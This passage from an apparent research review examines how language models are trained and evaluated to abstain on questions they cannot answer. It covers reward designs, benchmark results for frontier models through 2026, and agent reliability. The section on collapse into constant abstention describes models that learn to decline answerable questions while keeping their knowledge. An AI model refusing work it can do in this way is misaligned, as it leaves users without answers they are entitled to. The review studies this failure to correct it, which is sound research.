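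Before abstention training, the 3B model refused answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Adding five examples to the prompt, still without training, raised its refusal rate to 59% on unanswerable questions but only to 23% on answerable ones, for an estimated AUROC of 0.75. The model evidently had most of the ability already, and the examples showed when to use it.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, modified the three-way reward. Their method adds $1-2\hat{p}$ to the learning signal for abstaining, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers in a group that are right. They criticize the three-way reward for fixing the threshold at 0.5 regardless of the question's difficulty. But their adjustment also changes sign at 0.5, so it strengthens the existing incentive without moving the threshold.

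Llama 3.1 8B trained with TIAR on 656 factual questions beat the same model trained with the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 AbstentionBench datasets, measured by F1 score, which combines abstention recall and precision. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because there was only one training run and TIAR would win on at least 17 datasets about a third of the time if the two methods were equally good.

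On a sample of FreshQA questions whose answers change over time, the TIAR model declined 71% of the outdated questions and answered 52% of the others correctly. Gemini 3, a much larger model, declined 20% of the outdated questions and answered 82% of the others correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also much larger, declined 73% and answered 64% of the others correctly, so high accuracy does not rule out frequent abstention on this sample.

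### Collapse into constant abstention

Other models can also end up refusing to answer anything, as the small Granite model did. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) explains how a penalty for errors can lead a model to abstain on everything and then keep it abstaining.

Suppose a model answers with probability $a$, and answering a question earns $m$ points on average. The expected reward is $am$. The model controls $a$ through a logit $v$, and

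$$\frac{d(am)}{dv} = a(1-a)\,m.$$

At $a = 0.5$ the factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25, but at $a = 0.001$ it is about 0.001. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no signal that answering would have earned more reward. Training often includes a KL anchor, an extra term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor, so it disappears too.

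A model can learn to abstain on every question even if it knows many answers. For example, a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers sets the best threshold for answering at 82%. If half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and the rest have a 20% chance, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. Answering everything therefore averages −1.475, while the ideal policy answers only the easy half and averages 0.225. But the quickest way to reduce the losses is to answer both kinds of question less often, because the same parameters affect both. As the model answers fewer questions, its average reward rises towards 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

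GRPO can make this worse, because it also divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If one response in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, the training signal for the answer has size $\sqrt{7}$ regardless of the penalty for being wrong. Once answers are rare, a penalty of 4.5 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence above which training favors answering falls from 82% to 50%.

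Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On 500 questions that the model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right, so the collapse had damaged its policy for when to answer without removing its knowledge. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

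A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the model chose between answering and refusing with its first token, and the researchers picked the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. Answering everything may not have lost points in Wei and colleagues' training, which also used a penalty of only 1.

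Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model always answers and reports a confidence, as in RLCR, and a threshold is applied afterwards to select which answers to show. The incentive to report confidence accurately, $2(p-q)$, does not shrink when the reported confidence is near 0% or 100%. They recommend a weight above 1 on correctness, because at RLCR's weight of 1 a model that is always wrong and reports 0% has no incentive to improve. In their experiments this training raised both coverage and accuracy, but they read the confidence from the model's activations, so the method remains untested for percentages stated in words.

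Arora and colleagues kept abstention in training and changed the objective instead. Maze-solving networks and language models collapsed in their experiments too when they used ordinary methods with an intermediate reward $c$ for falling back. Their replacement, GracefulRL, maximizes

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\bigl(1-P(\text{error})\bigr).$$

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so constant abstention is no longer a comfortable place to stop. If a model attempts a question with probability $a$ and its attempts succeed with probability $p$, the best choice is

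$$a = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1-c}{1-p}\right).$$

The model should always answer when $p$ is at least $c$, as under the ordinary reward, and sometimes answer when $p$ is lower. With $c = 0.8$, it would answer half of the time at $p = 0.6$ and a quarter of the time at $p = 0.2$, so it would answer wrongly 20% of the time in both cases. These extra attempts make the model less cautious, but they continue to provide feedback on whether its answers are correct.

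A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way cut its error rate on AIME, a maths competition, from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Even so, at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

### Thresholds without abstention training

As with SelectiveNet, a lower selective risk after training may come from better abstention or just from better answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two. They compared systems at the same coverage $C$ and wrote the risk as

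$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{C} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-C}{C}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate on all questions. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and a system answers 60 and declines 40. If 32 of the declined questions would have been errors, 18 errors remain among the 60 answers, and the risk is 30%. If training also corrects six more answers than it spoils, 12 errors remain and the risk falls to 20%, even though the system is no better at choosing what to decline.

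They applied this to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. A threshold on the original model's semantic entropy reached 84.6% without any training. Mean token log-probability reached 59.5%, so a comparison with that score alone would have made the trained models seem especially good at choosing which questions to decline. The trained models' remaining advantage over semantic entropy came from better answers.

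Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models for accuracy alone, using a right-or-wrong reward, and added a threshold afterwards. Each row of the table gives average selective risk at the coverage of the model trained to abstain. The probe uses the model's activations, and UCPO is a newer method that adjusts the reward signal during training.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, probe |
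| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than applying a threshold to a model with no extra training. TruthRL roughly tied with accuracy training plus a threshold. Across three versions of TruthRL, the probe's risk averaged 1.5 points lower, but that advantage came entirely from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model. TruthRL was very slightly ahead on the other two models.

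A threshold is also easier to adjust than an abstention reward. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should move the best threshold from 25% to 50% to 75%, but coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, Granite's coverage went from 100% to 0% over a similar range of rewards. Changing the reward therefore seems to be an unreliable way to control coverage, because the effect can be too small or too large.

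On factual questions, these models mostly lacked a policy for when to abstain, and setting a threshold on a good existing confidence score could supply one. Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals worse, especially in Llama, but a newly fitted probe performed almost as well as before, so the information was still in the activations.

Terven and colleagues found that a trained score can improve selective prediction in Qwen3 14B. They compared reinforcement learning with a stated penalty, a threshold on calibrated P(True), and a selector, which is a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict correctness. On trivia, the selector answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, while P(True) answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. The selector's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for P(True). Using the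 same 8,000 grades only to rescale P(True) brought no improvement, so the selector's gain comes from better ranking of answers by how likely they are to be correct.

None of the three changes to the reinforcement learning reliably helped, and the best version still scored well below the selector. The comparison is uneven because the reinforcement learning used only 504 questions and the selector used 2,000. Still, the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took about 24 hours, while the three selector runs took under two.

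The selector's success means P(True) was not the best score available, so a threshold alone could not have closed the gap. But the answering model itself never had to learn to abstain. The selector is much like the separate calibrator that Kamath and colleagues trained for BERT in 2020.

Arora and colleagues report the best results for a learned policy. On maths, GracefulRL gave more right answers at a lower error rate than RLCR with a threshold, over the whole range they tested. They did not measure how much of this gain came from better answering and how much from better abstaining, so Zhang and colleagues' explanation could apply here. That explanation applies less easily to Arora and colleagues' Minesweeper experiment, where each move changes what the model will know next and there is no finished answer to score. When a system has to act in steps, knowing when to stop may be part of doing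 the task well. With a fallback reward of 0.5 for surviving without clearing the board, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%.

### Unfamiliar questions

Training improved abstention much less on datasets not used in training. Abstain-R1's estimated AUROC rose from 0.38 to 0.82 on Abstain-Test, which comes from the same datasets as its fine-tuning examples, but only from 0.64 to 0.69 on Abstain-QA. On SelfAware, another unseen benchmark, it declined 91% of unanswerable questions, up from 82%. Liang and colleagues report no refusal rate for SelfAware's answerable questions, so the model may have declined more questions of both kinds.

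GracefulRL has a similar problem. After training only on maths, the 4-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.677 on AbstentionBench with its most cautious prompt, compared with 0.590 for the standard Qwen3 model of that size. On a test where half the questions are unanswerable, a model that abstained on every question would score 0.667. The more useful finding is that the cautious and optimistic prompts still changed how often the model abstained on history and medicine, although it had seen them only with maths problems.

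Ranking carried over to new datasets better than confidence values did. RLCR's AUROC stayed almost the same, while its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Terven and colleagues trained their selector on trivia and tested it on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. It ranked answers much better than P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65, but its probabilities were too high. At a threshold of 65%, no more than 35% of the accepted answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. At 85%, the limit was 15%, and 34% were wrong.

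Every method Terven and colleagues tested on NQ-Open scored below a system that never answers. Strict grading accounts for some of this. A partial review found many acceptable answers among those marked wrong, and correcting those grades raised the selector's score to just under zero. The rest is a calibration problem. A few hundred graded NQ-Open answers might have fixed it, since calibrating the selector on trivia had taken only 500.

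## Frontier models on one abstention test, November 2025 to December 2026

Most of the training experiments above used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of the largest commercial models publish little about their training, so the main evidence on those models comes from outside tests. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched one such test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025 and has continued to run it on new models.

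### How the test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 short-answer questions across 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones and kept those that were hard for leading models. One question is which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Models must answer without web search or other tools.

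The prompt tells the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context, because that is better than getting the answer wrong. It gives no confidence threshold and doesn't mention the scoring rule.

A second language model grades each reply. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply in which the tested model says it isn't certain counts as not attempted. "I don't know, but it could be A or B" also counts as not attempted, even if B is right.

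If a model gives $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers and abstains $a$ times, its accuracy is $c/(c+p+i+a)$. The other two measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

As with Wei and colleagues' three-way reward, answering raises the net score on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the break-even point to one third. For legal or medical questions, I think most users would want a threshold well above 50%. A model that follows the prompt closely may also apply a higher threshold, since it isn't told that a wrong answer subtracts only as much as a right answer adds.

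### Two problems with the hallucination rate

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the launch paper. The lowest actual attempt rate was 42%.

Very small models can have some of the lowest hallucination rates. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. On the March 2026 leaderboard, Gemma 3 270M, with 0.27 billion parameters, had a rate of 32%, compared with 50% for Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 97% of Gemma's definite answers were wrong.

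The hallucination rate can also make a very good model look bad. Suppose a model is 95% confident in every answer and right 95% of the time. It should answer every question, which gives it a net score of 90. But it never abstains on the 5% of questions it gets wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100%.

Selective risk helps with both problems. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate times 1 minus accuracy, and dividing it by the share answered either rightly or wrongly gives the selective risk. (This leaves out partially correct answers, which Artificial Analysis counts as neither.)

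### The effect of size

At launch, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with parameter count among models with public weights, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Some small models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had better net scores than models of similar or larger size.

The March figures show the same pattern within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The last two columns are calculated from accuracy and hallucination rate. The three models with 35 billion or more parameters use only some of those parameters for each token.

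| Total parameters | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 12.8% | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| 9 billion | 14.7% | 82% | 70% | 83% |
| 27 billion | 21.0% | 80% | 63% | 75% |
| 35 billion | 20.5% | 84% | 67% | 77% |
| 122 billion | 24.7% | 85% | 64% | 72% |
| 397 billion | 31.4% | 89% | 61% | 66% |

The largest model's answers were correct more often than the smallest's, but it was also less likely to abstain on a question it couldn't get right. About two thirds of its answers were wrong, and it would have scored higher by declining every question, so its high hallucination rate can't be excused the way the imaginary 95% model's can.

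Llama 3.1's hallucination rate shows no clear trend with model size. It was 42% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 75% for the 70-billion one in March, and 51% for the 405-billion one in the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The 405-billion model had a better net score than larger versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

### The leading models over a year

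The table shows the leading model on each measure at five dates. The April figures are from that month's edition of the same leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and the December figures are from a revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Date | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
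| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | Gemini 3 Pro, 56% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 25% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| December 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

Small differences between scores from different dates mean little. For example, xAI's Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% at launch and 41% in March.

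Accuracy and net score rose a lot over the year. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the hallucination rates of the models with the highest net scores at the start and end of the year can be calculated from their accuracy and net scores.

| | Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 36% | 79% |
| Wrong | 31% | 12% |
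| Declined or partially correct | 33% | 9% |
| Hallucination rate | 49% | 57% |
| Selective risk | 46% | 13% |

Fable 5.2 gave far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, but mainly because it could answer far more of the questions. On the questions it didn't get right, it was no more likely to abstain. Its hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, because the published scores are rounded. On these numbers, abstention lagged accuracy. But Fable 5.2 was right on 87% of the questions it answered, which makes its readiness to answer much easier to defend.

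The comparison is inexact because the test changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, added new ones and changed the grading model. Removing questions that a model gets right lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate, which counts only the questions it doesn't get right. Fable 5.2's 79% therefore probably understates the gain in knowledge. The new questions and the new grader could have moved the hallucination rate in either direction.

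### Sudden changes between versions

Hallucination rates have changed much more within single companies than a comparison of the net-score leaders shows. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of questions right at its release in November 2025, 14 points more than the previous best model. Its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor's. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the version released three months later had a hallucination rate of 50%, with about the same accuracy. By December 2026, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%.

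Google charged the same price for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 3 Pro, and the new version used only about 2% more tokens on Artificial Analysis' full set of tests. This suggests, but does not prove, that the two models were similar in size and that the fall came from post-training.

OpenAI's rates have gone up and down. In the March figures, the rate was 82% for GPT-5, 51% for GPT-5.1, 80% for GPT-5.2 and 87% for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate later reached 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then dropped to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher than Sol's. If Astra's accuracy was 60%, for example, wrong answers fell from about 40 to 20 per 100 questions while right answers rose from 56 to 60.

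Some of the earlier swings come from comparing different effort settings, which control how long a model reasons. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 ran at high effort and the next two models at extra-high. At medium effort the rate was 80% for GPT-5 and 61% for GPT-5.2.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the revised test, behind Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.2 had a hallucination rate of about 57%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Differences in size or general ability are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between two leading models.

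### Better ranking or a stricter threshold?

A model can lower its hallucination rate by getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, or by abstaining more. Abstaining more should also reduce the number of questions it answers correctly, so accuracy and attempt rates help to separate the two explanations. The March figures are precise enough to try separating them for Google's two models.

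| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 29% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 18 fewer questions per 100 than Gemini 3 Pro. If it had the same factual knowledge and had declined 18 questions at random from those Gemini 3 Pro answered, it would have given about 11 fewer correct answers. The actual drop was less than one, so it must have been quite good at choosing which questions to decline.

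The estimate of how well Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones depends on the share of questions it would have got right if it had answered everything. If that share is 55.9%, as for Gemini 3 Pro, the bell-curve approximation used earlier gives an AUROC of about 0.94. If the share is 5 points higher, and the model declined some questions it would have got right, the estimate falls to 0.79.

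Neither estimate shows that the ranking improved. Gemini 3 Pro declined too few questions for its results to show much about how well its confidence ranked its answers. It may have had an equally good internal signal and not used it, as with several models in the experiments above. The fall from 88% to 50% could therefore be due entirely to a change in abstention policy.

Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a threshold strict enough to give Gemini 3.1 Pro a 4% rate would have reduced its accuracy from 55% to about 41% if its AUROC was 0.94, and to about 24% if it was 0.79. If Gemini 4 Argon got much more than 41% right on comparable questions, it must have higher accuracy than Gemini 3.1 Pro before abstaining, or its confidence must better separate right answers from wrong ones.

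The December leaderboard also sets an upper limit on Argon's accuracy. The third-highest net score was 64, so Argon's was no higher, and with a hallucination rate of 4% its accuracy was at most about 66%. Fable 5.2 therefore gave at least 13 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon, but also 10 or 11 more wrong ones. Fable 5.2 is the better choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but Argon might well be better if a wrong answer does twice as much harm.

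How often a model answers can also vary with its reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 answered 38% of all questions correctly and 38% incorrectly at medium effort, compared with 44% correctly and 45% incorrectly at extra-high effort. Longer reasoning may produce plausible answers to questions the model would otherwise have declined.

The March figures include many models tested both with and without reasoning. On AbstentionBench, reasoning training reduced abstention in the two models that Kirichenko and colleagues could compare directly. The effect of reasoning varies much more on AA-Omniscience, as the seven examples in the table show.

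| Model | Right, without reasoning | Right, with reasoning | Wrong, without reasoning | Wrong, with reasoning | Hallucination rate, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 29% | 38% | 64% | 32% | 90% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 46% | 42% | 33% | 76% → 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% | 33% | 71% | 54% | 93% → 82% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28% | 32% | 37% | 32% | 51% → 47% |
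| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 24% | 31% | 60% | 61% | 80% → 89% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% | 34% | 37% | 42% | 48% → 65% |
| GLM-4.6 | 21% | 27% | 52% | 69% | 66% → 95% |

Reasoning made all seven models more accurate, but its effect on wrong answers varied. It halved them for GPT-5.1 and increased them by a third for GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 64% of questions both with and without reasoning and got more of them right with it, so its improvement didn't come from abstaining more. It could have come from better recall, a better choice of which questions to answer, or both. Differences in post-training seem the most likely reason that the effects of reasoning differ so much between models.

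The developers have said little about what changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too general to explain why it abstains more than GPT-5.6 Sol. A change in rewards would fit the training experiments described earlier, but so would better-chosen training examples or a threshold on an internal confidence score.

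Memorising the published questions is a poor explanation for Google's latest results. Artificial Analysis had publicly released a tenth of the original test, but it removed those questions from version 1.1, where Argon and Carbon still had rates of 4%. Developers could have trained their models on similar questions of their own. That would be a legitimate way to teach abstention, but the gains might be smaller on other kinds of question.

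### A place in the overall index

Kalai and colleagues argued that a few specialised hallucination tests could not outweigh the main leaderboards, which mostly reward guessing. AA-Omniscience now counts towards one of those leaderboards, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In version 5.0.1 of the index, the test has a weight of 15%, of which 10% is for accuracy and 5% for 1 minus the hallucination rate. With accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $H$ as fractions, a model therefore earns

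$$10A + 5(1-H)$$

of the 100 available points. Declining everything earns 5 points, the same as answering everything and getting half of it right. A developer that wants a high place on the index thus has a direct reason to reduce guessing.

The formula can lower a model's score for correctly answering a question it would otherwise have declined, because the hallucination rate is a share of the questions the model does not get right. Fable 5.2's results are worth about 10.04 points, with 7.90 from accuracy and 2.14 from the hallucination rate. If it had correctly answered one more question per 100 instead of declining it, its accuracy would have risen to 80%. But its 12 wrong answers would then have been a share of 20 questions instead of 21, raising its hallucination rate to 60% and lowering its total to 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00.

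More generally, answering one more question instead of declining it raises the total only if the probability of being right is above

$$\frac{1}{2(1-A) + (1-H)}.$$

That threshold is 56% for a model with Claude 4.1 Opus's results and 72% for one with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. For Fable 5.2 it is above 100%, so no answer could be certain enough to meet it. The index therefore rewards caution more strongly as models become more accurate, while the net score keeps the same 50% threshold for every model. A highly accurate model can still gain by replacing wrong answers with right ones or abstentions.

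It isn't clear how much this incentive has affected developers. AA-Omniscience was already part of the index in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's most accurate model on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol came out later and still had a hallucination rate of 92%.

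## What the trends forecast

A model's error rate can fall because its accuracy rises or because it guesses less, so a decline doesn't by itself show that models are learning to abstain. The share of all questions answered wrongly is $(1-A)H$, where $A$ is accuracy and $H$ is the hallucination rate. The table gives this share for a few combinations of $A$ and $H$, leaving out partially correct answers.

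| Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Declined | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 60% | 12% | 8% | 13% |
| 90% | 60% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 80% | 30% | 6% | 14% | 7% |
| 80% | 4% | 0.8% | 19.2% | 1% |

In the first three rows, the model becomes far more trustworthy, but it still guesses instead of abstaining on 60% of the questions it can't get right. To bring wrong answers down to 1% of all questions, a model with a hallucination rate of 60% would need an accuracy of 98.3%, while one with a rate of 4% would need only 75%. Error forecasts therefore depend heavily on the assumed hallucination rate, which has changed much less regularly than accuracy.

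### Earlier forecasts

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that hallucination would be in a "much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years (Fortune, 2023), which is too vague to check. A former Google researcher made a bolder forecast in Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024). A year and a half later, the best model on AA-Omniscience gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones, although the test's questions were chosen to be hard.

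In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, published in February 2025, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen fitted straight lines to results from a public hallucination leaderboard, using 72 models with known release dates and 62 with estimated sizes. Hallucination rates fell by 3 percentage points a year, and by 3 points for each tenfold increase in size. The trend by release date reaches zero in February 2027, and the trend by size reaches zero at about 10 trillion parameters, a size Nielsen expected around the same time. He did not take zero literally, but expected hallucinations to be insignificant in most domains by then.

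The agreement between the two dates adds little evidence, because both lines come from the same leaderboard. A straight line also has the wrong shape for an error rate, since it predicts negative rates after 2027. And the leaderboard doesn't test abstention. On it, models summarize an article, and a classifier looks for claims the article doesn't support.

Vectara, the company behind the leaderboard, replaced the test around November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out. The new version has over 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, and many are longer and harder. Rates rose sharply. Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%, and the rates for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The rates rose because the test changed, not because the models got worse at summarizing, so the new figures can't be used to extend Nielsen's line.

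### Reliability of agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about two years. The agents worked on 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The study uses twelve measures of reliability, in four groups.

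| Property | Measures | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (AUROC), Brier score | Ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 after the task |
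| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Have a language model review the record |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and 1 minus the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters.

Accuracy rose steadily with release date, while overall reliability rose much more slowly. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reports that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and a seventh as fast on the other. Kahn gives the one-seventh figure for customer service but appears to have swapped the benchmarks, since Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains there and barely any on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable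 on GAIA than their predecessors.

These ratios overstate the lag somewhat, because reliability had less room to rise. On the tracker's leaderboard, the least reliable agent has an accuracy of 17% and a reliability of 0.69, while the most reliable has 75% and 0.87. Accuracy differs by 58 points and reliability by only 18. But the most reliable agent's distance from a perfect score is 70% smaller in accuracy and 58% smaller in reliability, a much narrower gap.

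The predictability results matter most for abstention. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, but discrimination improved on τ-bench and stagnated or got worse on GAIA. On GAIA, newer agents were therefore better at estimating how often they succeed but no better at telling which tasks they had failed. Across the 15 agents on the leaderboard, accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with calibration but only 0.42 with AUROC, which measures discrimination. With so few agents, the second correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance. The most accurate agent has an AUROC of 0.54, tied for the lowest.

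The leaderboard suggests that models may have become less overconfident because accuracy rose to meet average confidence, which stayed near 80%, as Shen found in much smaller models. This explanation is simpler than that of Rabanser and colleagues, who think post-training reduced overconfidence. Average confidence is at most accuracy plus calibration error, which comes to 81% for the least accurate agent and 82% for the best calibrated one.

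The agents had no option to decline a task, so these results concern confidence scores, not abstention policies. A few tasks can also change the results a lot. If an agent fails 5 of the 26 τ-bench tasks and its AUROC is around 0.65, the standard error from one run is about 0.13. Running the same 26 tasks again reduces this error only partly.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy alone will make agents reliable only when it is nearly perfect, and that today's agents are far from that point. But their predictability score partly depends on accuracy. An agent that reports its true success rate $a$ as its confidence on every task has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, so its predictability rises from 0.75 to 0.84 as accuracy goes from 50% to 80%, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it failed from those it completed.

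In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through their results reaches 100% reliability in three years. They doubt this forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. The best agents then scored about 85%, so the straight line gains 5 points a year. If the remaining gap instead shrinks by a constant proportion, starting at the same pace, agents are still about 5.5 points short of 100% after three years and take about eight years to reach 99%.

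### A scaling law for calibration in long texts

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) fits a scaling law to a different kind of calibration. A model is entropy calibrated if its average uncertainty while writing its own text equals its average loss on human text. Most pretrained models become too uncertain as they write, because a small error becomes part of the context and makes the next one more likely.

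Cao and colleagues explain this with rare words. A model that has seen a word only once in training may produce it and then lose the thread. If word frequencies fall off as $1/\text{rank}^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a word after $m$ training examples is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because new rare words keep turning up. (Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays that appear only once has the same basis.) For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the exponent is −1/3.

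Measurements on four model families, from about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, roughly matched these predictions. Cutting the error tenfold takes $10^{10}$ times as much data with an exponent of −0.1, and a thousand times as much with −1/3. Instruction tuning, by contrast, lowered the uncertainty directly, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little of it.

This is evidence that calibration can improve very slowly with scale and change quickly with post-training. But it concerns long passages of text, and a model could be poorly calibrated on those and still decline short questions when it should.

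### Traps in extrapolating

A less obvious problem than a change of test is that the hallucination rate covers different questions as the model learns. Suppose a model misses 50 of 100 questions. It guesses on half of the 30 that are obscure and three quarters of the 20 that are misleading, which makes 30 guesses and a hallucination rate of 60%. A newer version learns 25 of the obscure answers and 5 of the misleading ones, but still guesses on the same share of the remaining questions of each kind. It now guesses on about 14 of the 20 questions it misses, so its rate rises to 69%.

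Abstention therefore seems to get worse although the policy has not changed. It can also seem to improve if a model learns the misleading answers first. Comparing an old and a new model only on the questions that both get wrong would remove much of this effect, but public leaderboards usually give only totals. The same effect could explain part of the decline in discrimination on GAIA, since the remaining failures may be harder to spot.

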